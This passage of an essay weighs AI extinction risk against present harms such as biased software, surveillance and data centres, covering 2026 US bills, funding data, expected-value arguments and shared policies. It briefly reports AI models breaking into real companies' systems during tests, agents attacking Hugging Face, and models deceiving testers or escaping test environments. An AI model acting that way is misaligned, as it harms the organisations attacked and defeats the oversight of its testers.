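The most serious threat in Washington to protections against present harms came in June 2026, with a draft called the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a bill that would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Talk of extinction could push present harms out of law through a deal like this, in which legislators worried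 about catastrophe get audits, companies get relief from state laws, and the people those laws would have protected lose that protection.

How much they would have lost depends on what counts as "development". A freeze on laws about training models might not affect rules on hiring software, although companies would surely have argued for a broad reading. The bargain failed anyway. Unions, consumer groups and House Democrats objected. Not everyone worried about catastrophe supported it either, since a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

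By December the terms had changed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up tests for advanced models and could block dangerous ones.

- **The SAFE AI Act** would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast a model's abilities grow. Developers would be liable when their models harm outsiders in ways nobody intended.
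- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the checks.
- **The FRONTIER Act** also relies on independent organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards. The original version, from July, aimed at catastrophic risk and a single national standard, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports.

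The warnings clearly helped get these bills proposed. Five days after Coxon's resignation, Adam Schiff, who wrote the MONITOR Act, said in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that he had heard about "the existential threat to humankind for years" (Schiff, 2026). The bills do not mainly target biased hiring, surveillance or low pay. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule partly addresses present harms, because it would help a company whose systems a model had broken into, which has already happened.

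None of the three is law, but in 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. Its supporters could point to identifiable victims, and almost nobody wanted to be seen opposing it. Extinction has had far more publicity than deepfakes, but Congress has passed no comparable law on it.

Some groups that work on present harms have joined the campaign for frontier rules. In September, Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen joined the Future of Life Institute in a letter to Senate leaders demanding binding standards, independent audits and freedom for states to go further (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026). These groups evidently don't think every gain for one cause is a loss for the other. Still, the letter lists safer chatbots for children under "other important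 measures", outside the minimum they demanded. If Congress passed only that minimum and then lost interest, the critics would have been partly right.

### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November 2026, eight weeks after Coxon resigned, Americans in ten states voted directly on a present harm, through 41 local measures to restrict data centres. Voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them, as Political Wire reports in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026) found that opponents cited electricity bills, water and air pollution.

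These voters plainly still cared about their electricity bills after two months of headlines about extinction. But campaigners usually need months to get a measure onto a ballot, so the September alarm came too late to keep many measures off. Data centres are also unusually visible, with gas turbines that residents can see from the road. There was no comparable wave of votes on facial recognition or on benefits software, whose fraud scores nobody can see.

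### Searches, followers and grants

The most direct search for evidence that talk of extinction has diverted attention or funding from present harms dates from late 2023. It covered policy, Google searches, Twitter followers and grants. Its author, who works in AI governance and was writing for an effective altruist audience, acknowledged being closer to the people who worry about extinction than to their critics.

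For the searches, the author used data from January 2022 onwards and a simple causal model. General interest in AI raises searches for existential risk and for, say, algorithmic bias, so the model removes that shared influence and treats what is left as the effect of one on the other. For most of the 14 search terms, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Four were clearer:

| Search term | Effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in searches for existential risk |
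|---|---|
| Emily Bender | +0.4 standard deviations |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 |
| Copyright | −0.3 |

The author concluded that only copyright might have suffered, but the estimate for "AI ethics" is also negative with 95% confidence. Those two terms are subjects, whereas the two that gained are the names of AI industry critics. Journalists who cover extinction often call a critic for the opposing view, so perhaps the critics became better known while readers learned no more about the harms. Four results are too few to establish this, and the model doesn't account for other influences, such as the copyright lawsuits then in the news.

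The raw figures look better for present harms. Searches for algorithmic bias, AI ethics and copyright were higher after the alarm of spring 2023 than before, and several prominent critics gained Twitter followers faster. Searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell, although the model doesn't attribute the fall to talk of extinction. *Nature*'s editorial, in an extract that the AI Now Institute republished, had criticized the usual stories of doom for omitting the arms race in AI weapons already under way.

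Grants to organisations that work on present harms mostly grew too. Dividing each grant by the number of years it covers gives these figures:

| Funder and recipient | 2021 grant, per year | 2023 grant, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation to the Algorithmic Justice League | $114,000 | $443,000 |
| Ford Foundation to the Distributed AI Research Institute | $333,000 | $550,000 |
| MacArthur Foundation to AI for the People | $100,000 | $175,000 |

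In 2021, the MacArthur Foundation also gave $1 million over two years to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded. The 2023 data include no follow-up grant. Foundations can take many months to decide on grants, so the 2023 data could show only the fastest effects of extinction talk on funding.

Later figures are patchy, but they don't suggest that money moved from one cause to the other. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, promised $500 million over five years for the Humanity AI initiative, which covers work, education, democracy and culture. The British government had put an initial £100 million into the body that became its AI Security Institute. Much private money for AI safety comes from donors who took up the cause because they feared extinction and who probably wouldn't have funded groups that study biased software instead.

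The largest known cut to research on present harms was unrelated to fears of an AI takeover. In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation began cancelling grants on diversity and misinformation, subjects that overlap with research on biased and deceptive AI, because the grants no longer matched the administration's priorities.

Searches are only a rough substitute for press coverage, because a newspaper can run fewer stories about facial recognition in a month when readers search for it more.

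### Who gains from calling the danger a hoax?

Calling extinction a distraction can also push present harms aside if politicians use that charge to reject all rules on AI. On 14 September 2026, Trump called the danger a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also described "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers", which put people who object to a gas turbine near their homes in the same alleged conspiracy as people who fear superintelligence.

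Trump opposed AI regulation before he used the word "hoax". Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, describes the posts as an escalation of a long-standing policy. In December 2025 Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the order singled out Colorado's law on discrimination, which does not concern extinction. The hoax charge gave him a new argument against regulation. David Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that the fears were "becoming a panic" and that safety was the developers' job.

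The administration called takeover a hoax but still acted on the dangers of advanced models. Two weeks after the posts, the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry, though the vice-president still preferred working with companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Hashim and colleagues report that by December a White House task force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors before the end of the year. The administration's order against state laws such as Colorado's still stood at that point.

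In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, also warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out "proximate challenges". Meta later opposed California's bill on catastrophic risk and refused to sign the European code. Warnings like Clegg's are useful to anyone who wants fewer rules on future AI products. It would be unfair to hold that against Buolamwini or Gebru, who make a similar argument because they want stricter rules on existing products.

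### Comparing similar legislatures

We can't observe what would have happened in 2023 without the extinction statement, but differences between American states come close to a natural experiment. The states have similar institutions and deal with the same companies, but their newspapers and politicians discuss extinction to different degrees. Researchers could count each state's bills on present harms before and after a surge of alarm about extinction, then compare the changes in states with large and small surges.

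Suppose, with invented numbers, that such bills rose from 10 to 14 a session in states with heavy coverage of extinction, and from 10 to 16 in states with little coverage. If the number would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both groups, the alarm would have led to two fewer bills a session in the first group, even though the number rose in both. Before-and-after comparisons within a single legislature, including those based on Biden's order and on California, cannot detect such an effect.

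The count would have to include bills that never got a hearing, since most bills crowded off the agenda fail without public notice. Researchers would also need to list the harms in advance, account for lobbying and which party holds power, and give a ban on biased hiring software more weight than a study commission. The same design would work for newspapers, counting stories instead of bills. For foundations, it would require records of rejected applications, which few publish.

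Most state legislatures meet again in January 2027, for the first full sessions since the alarm of September.

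## How should attention be divided between an uncertain catastrophe and present harms?

Legislators with time for one more AI bill, or a foundation with money for one more grant, may have to choose between preventing a possible catastrophe and reducing existing harms. One way to choose is to compare expected values, multiplying how bad each outcome would be by how likely it is. By this method, preventing even an unlikely catastrophe can deserve a lot of money, but many critics of talk about AI takeover reject the method.

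### The case for acting despite uncertainty

Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 1% chance that AI will kill all 8.2 billion people alive, or 82 million expected deaths. If $100 million of safety research cut that chance from 1% to 0.9999%, it would save 8,200 expected lives at about $12,000 each. If the initial chance were 0.01% and the research cut it by the same proportion, it would save 82 expected lives at about $1.2 million each.

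Whether that is good value depends on what else the money could buy. The US Department of Transportation values a life at $11.8 million when it evaluates safety measures, so both figures look cheap. But governments usually count only their own citizens, and Americans are about 4% of the world's population. If only American lives count, the research costs about $300,000 per life at a 1% chance and $30 million at 0.01%, which is too much by the department's standard. Charities that hand out malaria nets save a life for roughly $5,000, which is less than the research costs per life even at a 1% chance.

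The assumption that research would cut the risk by one ten-thousandth matters as much as the assumed 1% chance of catastrophe, though people argue about it far less. If the research were a hundred times less effective, saving each life would cost $1.2 million, even at a 1% chance. Research that accidentally sped up dangerous AI would cause deaths.

Shulman and Thornley (2024) propose in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* that the United States spend up to $400 billion over a decade on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They estimate that this would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, saving 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value those lives at $646 billion, even with a low official value for each life and a steep discount for delay. However, the 0.1-point figure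 is their own judgement, and most of the money would go on protection against pandemics, with only about $10 billion for AI.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, gets a much larger figure for AI alone. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person. In most of the scenarios he models, it makes sense for the United States to spend at least 1% of GDP a year (roughly $300 billion) on reducing the risk, even if future generations are given no weight. Jones also points out that the country gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. The comparison makes his case look stronger than it is, because the virus was already killing people and governments had some idea of what would slow it down.

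Another reason to act early is that nobody could correct the mistake after an existential catastrophe. A country can scrap a discriminatory benefits system, compensate the families and write better rules. Deaths from present harms are also irreversible, but survivors can change the system that caused them. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) calls an outcome that allows no recovery "ruin". It argues that no finite benefit can make up for any chance of ruin, because the harm lasts forever and is therefore in effect infinite.

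Preparation also takes time. *Radical Optionality*, a paper on how governments should prepare for AI, assumes a real possibility that AI will, within ten years, change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. It argues that governments will need years to build the capacity to oversee such a technology, so they can't wait until it exists to start. The EU, for example, proposed the AI Act about five years before it could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

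### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not use estimates of the probability of extinction by AI to make policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that these estimates rest on personal judgement, and call them "feelings dressed up as numbers". An insurer can predict car accidents from the records of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and governments will develop.

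Estimates of the risk vary widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction by 2100, but a quarter of the experts said 0.25% or less and a quarter said 12% or more. The table applies some of these estimates to the earlier example.

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Source of the estimate | Expected lives saved by $100 million | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
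| 12% | AI experts, upper quartile | 98,400 | $1,000 |
| 3% | AI experts, median | 24,600 | $4,100 |
| 0.38% | Superforecasters, median | 3,100 | $32,000 |
| 0.25% | AI experts, lower quartile | 2,050 | $49,000 |
| One in a million | Invented | 0.8 | $122 million |

The research beats malaria nets in the top two rows and loses in the others.

A forecaster's track record doesn't help us choose between estimates of extinction risk. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. Their forecasts would differ rarely and only slightly, so it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster was better. Someone could therefore predict elections very well and still overestimate the chance of extinction a thousandfold.

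They also object on political grounds. A government that restricts what people may build owes them a justification, and a guess that reasonable people reject isn't good enough.

This is a good reason not to base a law on the difference between 3% and 0.38%, but a weaker reason to do nothing. A reader commented under the essay that uncertainty affects both sides of the argument. If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI would probably increase it. A government that spends nothing on the danger is also guessing, because it assumes the risk is negligible.

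Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that giving numbers makes forecasters accountable, because others can check who has been right about AI progress. This can't work for predictions of extinction, but it does work for predictions that come true or fail within a few years, and Narayanan and Kapoor also find such predictions useful.

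A more promising reply is to describe the risk with more than one number. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) describes a six-sided die of which we have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. We know of one star, so the evidence supports rolling a star with a strength of 1/6, which he calls Belief. Only two sides are known to be blank, so up to four could have a star, and the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star, but that would hide how much they don't know.

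Two experts could both put the chance of extinction at 25% for very different reasons. One might have strong evidence on both sides, with 25% of it pointing to catastrophe, and so have a case for restricting AI now. The other might have almost no evidence either way, so that the probability could lie anywhere between 0.1% (Belief) and 99.7% (Plausibility). That expert would have a better case for funding research. Lohn thinks most uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes from this lack of evidence. His method doesn't determine how much to spend, but it gives some reason to spend early money on tests and research.

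### When the stakes can justify anything

If the chance of extinction is one in a million, research to prevent it is very poor value at $122 million per life saved. Counting a quadrillion people who might live in the future if humanity survives lowers the cost to about $1,000 per life, which makes the research more cost-effective than malaria nets. If enough future people are counted, even the smallest probability of extinction can justify the spending.

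Richards and colleagues compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of eternal damnation outweighs any earthly sacrifice. Someone who took the wager at face value would give up family and politics to become a monk. Similarly, they argue, taking the AI version at face value would mean wanting to outlaw the chips that AI runs on, but they suspect that most AI researchers do not want this.

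We also can't use the argument from ruin to decide which technologies to worry about most, because it treats any chance of ruin as unacceptable, however small. The 2014 paper applies it to genetically modified organisms, and people have eaten modified crops for about thirty years.

Shulman and Thornley accept much of this objection, although they want more spending on catastrophes. They say a policy built on the value of future generations "overshoots". It could lead a government to cut pensions and medical care and to build underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation, which voters would never accept. They propose using the same cost-benefit analysis as for roads and pollution, which limits spending to roughly what people alive today would pay for their own safety. They think this would reduce existential risk almost as much as the extreme policy would.

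That seems right, and it weakens the comparison with Pascal's wager. Drivers who wear a seat belt every day against a small chance of a crash don't need an infinite payoff to justify it. The comparison works only if the chance of takeover is tiny. Richards and colleagues believe it is, but that is also an estimate, with no better foundation than the ones Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

### What do we owe to people harmed now?

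Expected value calculations count lives regardless of who caused the danger. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues object that "ethics is about more than doing the math". They want "AI justice" as well as AI safety, starting with the people AI already harms and the power of the companies responsible.

A man who owes his neighbour $5,000 can't keep the money on the grounds that a malaria charity would do more good with it. In the same way, the Dutch state owed compensation to the parents it wrongly treated as fraudsters, however few they were compared with 82 million expected deaths.

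The argument from justice is strong when it concerns redress, but it doesn't settle how to spend money that nobody is owed, such as a new research budget. The argument also applies to AI takeover, because it would be unjust for a few companies to expose 8.2 billion people, including those AI already harms, to even a small chance of death without asking them.

### Small harms that add up

Some writers reject the choice between present and future dangers. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that present harms could lead to an existential catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" risk, the usual story of sudden takeover, from "accumulative" risk, in which a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Accumulative risk doesn't require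 superintelligence or machines taking control.

Kasirzadeh's account draws on systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect each other. A small fault can spread through a network, other failures amplify it, and past some threshold the whole system changes abruptly. One failed power station can bring down a grid this way. She thinks economic, political and military systems are connected closely enough for something similar to happen to a civilisation.

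She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, in which several problems make one another harder to fix. Personal assistants manipulate their users, and fake recordings are so common that people can no longer agree on basic facts. Criminals turn household devices into networks that attack power grids. Governments respond with more surveillance, which makes citizens trust them less. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

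The scenario shows how the harms could interact but not how likely they are to end in permanent collapse. Societies have recovered from world wars and from pandemics far deadlier than Covid-19. They also have ways to stop harm from accumulating, such as the inquiry into the Dutch benefits scandal.

If Kasirzadeh is right, work on present harms also reduces existential risk, though on her account some harms add more to that risk than others. Attacks on power grids and the loss of reliable news could weaken a whole society, whereas a single wrongful arrest probably couldn't. Someone who worked on present harms only because of accumulative risk might therefore neglect the person wrongly arrested, even though justice is reason enough to help them.

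### Accountability first

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the European campaign group AlgorithmWatch, reaches a similar conclusion from an argument about rights. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to longtermist calculations that make every present concern look trivial by multiplying a guess by an almost infinite number of future people. They argue that these calculations only appear neutral, because human dignity is hard to put into an equation and so is left out, even though many moral views hold that nobody may violate a person's basic rights for the sake of a larger benefit elsewhere.

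They accept that work on present and future risks could support each other in theory, but they think cooperation breaks down in practice as long as one side's method always puts extinction first. They would rather assess how each system affects people's rights, give affected communities a say, and investigate real cases. Strong democratic institutions would also be better at handling whatever comes later. They suggest that human rights violations could erode democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against existential threats. They call this path to collapse about as plausible as one caused by misaligned AI, but offer little evidence for the comparison.

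Their criticism works well against calculations that include trillions of future people, but much less well against Jones's, which count nobody beyond the present generation. AlgorithmWatch and Jones also disagree about how much to spend. AlgorithmWatch thinks that longtermist causes receive "outsized resources", and cites $336 million that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, directed to alignment research. Most of Jones's scenarios call for spending at least one per cent of American GDP every year, which is about 900 times as much.

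### AI as a normal technology

In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect AI to change the world roughly as electricity and the internet did, over decades and under human control. They think the greatest dangers come from people and organisations using AI for their own ends, which leads to more inequality, surveillance and concentrated power. They say this roughly matches Kasirzadeh's concern with accumulative risk, but they doubt these harms would be existential.

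They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is different because no observation made today could reveal whether it will happen. The comparison is good, but it also supports studying takeover, since astronomers responded to the 2% chance by pointing more telescopes at the asteroid.

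They doubt a catastrophe mainly because organisations don't give important work to untested systems. If a robot was told to fetch paperclips quickly and stole them from the shop, its owners would shut it down long before they let it run a factory. Careful organisations do behave this way, but the argument depends on failures during testing being harmless. In the break-ins of 2026, models entered real companies' systems during tests.

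They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit damage of any kind, whatever its source. Better email filters protect people from fraud whether a human or a machine wrote the message. Hospitals and power grids need stronger defences against hackers, and companies that sell synthetic DNA should screen orders, whether or not AI is involved. Most of this would also help against a hostile AI system, unless the system could defeat every defence at once.

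That exception is the main point of disagreement. Forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion reply in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI will start to improve itself within two to ten years, and that calculations about what it can't do will then be worthless.

### Which measures serve both aims?

The two camps agree on several policies despite their different theories. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) brings Narayanan and Kapoor together with three of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives very soon. They all want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and governments with enough expertise to follow what AI companies are doing. They also agree that AI shouldn't control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that a secret intelligence explosion would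 be dangerous. But in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on these measures.

| Measure | Effect on takeover risk | Effect on present harms | Conflict between the aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Gives early warning of systems that escape control | Exposes patterns that single victims can't see | Little, if the rules cover both kinds of incident |
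| Whistleblower protection | Lets staff report a dangerous model | Lets staff report a harmful product | Almost none |
| Independent audits | Can look for deception and hacking ability | Can look for bias and error | Some, over auditors' time |
| Liability | Encourages care, but can't cover a catastrophe | Compensates victims who can prove the cause | Little |
| Limits on open release | Keep dangerous models from the public for a time | Reduce some harms and worsen others | Serious |
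| Pacing | Gives alignment research more time | Does little about systems already in use | Moderate |

Who benefits from incident reporting depends on the details of the rules. Laws limited to catastrophic risk, such as California's SB 53, leave out most present harms. Rules can also miss incidents involving advanced models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that, on a narrow reading of the act, incidents like the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face could go unreported. Journalists fill some of the gap, but a faulty benefits decision seldom makes the news.

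Whistleblower protection costs little, and the same law could protect both an engineer who thinks a model is deceiving its testers and one who knows that a chatbot's safeguards fail in long conversations. To help with other present harms, the law would also have to cover staff at police forces, benefits offices and employers that use AI.

Audits need more care, because testing a model for racial bias doesn't show whether it can escape its test environment, or vice versa. Legislators could require both tests, but a country with few qualified auditors would have to decide which systems to examine first. Research budgets are easier to divide. Narayanan and Kapoor think that compromise on regulation usually fails, but they call compromise on research funding "healthy".

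Liability works best when a living victim can prove what caused the harm, which rejected job applicants can seldom do. In a catastrophe, no company could pay the damages. A $2 trillion company's entire value would cover about 170,000 deaths at the Department of Transportation's value of a life, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to prevent 8 billion deaths than to prevent 170,000. Liability can still reduce takeover risk indirectly by making carelessness expensive in smaller incidents, such as break-ins.

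The sharpest conflict is over open-weight models. Nobody can recall a model once its developer publishes it, which is a strong reason to limit publication if the model might be dangerous. But limits would strengthen the few companies that keep their models closed, and Richards and colleagues warn that the limits could hinder efforts to promote transparency. Outside researchers would lose models they can examine freely. Even people who care only about present harms might disagree about limits, because open image models help abusers make deepfakes.

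Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limits would achieve little, because public models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but many people know how to build an AI model. To make limits last, governments would have to control more and more of what people may publish. This is a serious objection to a permanent ban, but a delay of a few months could still be worth having if software companies used it to fix flaws in their products. The slow repairs after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview suggest that delay alone isn't enough. Leicht's *Locked Down* reports that American officials are already "flirting with restrictions on open source".

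Slowing AI development conflicts less with work on present harms than critics often assume, mainly because most of those harms don't come from the most advanced models. A pause at Anthropic or OpenAI would not have changed the Dutch fraud scores or Uber drivers' pay. It could give regulators time to catch up with new products, and it would help people who live beside data centres if it led companies to build fewer of them. The people most likely to lose are patients waiting for treatments that better AI might find sooner.
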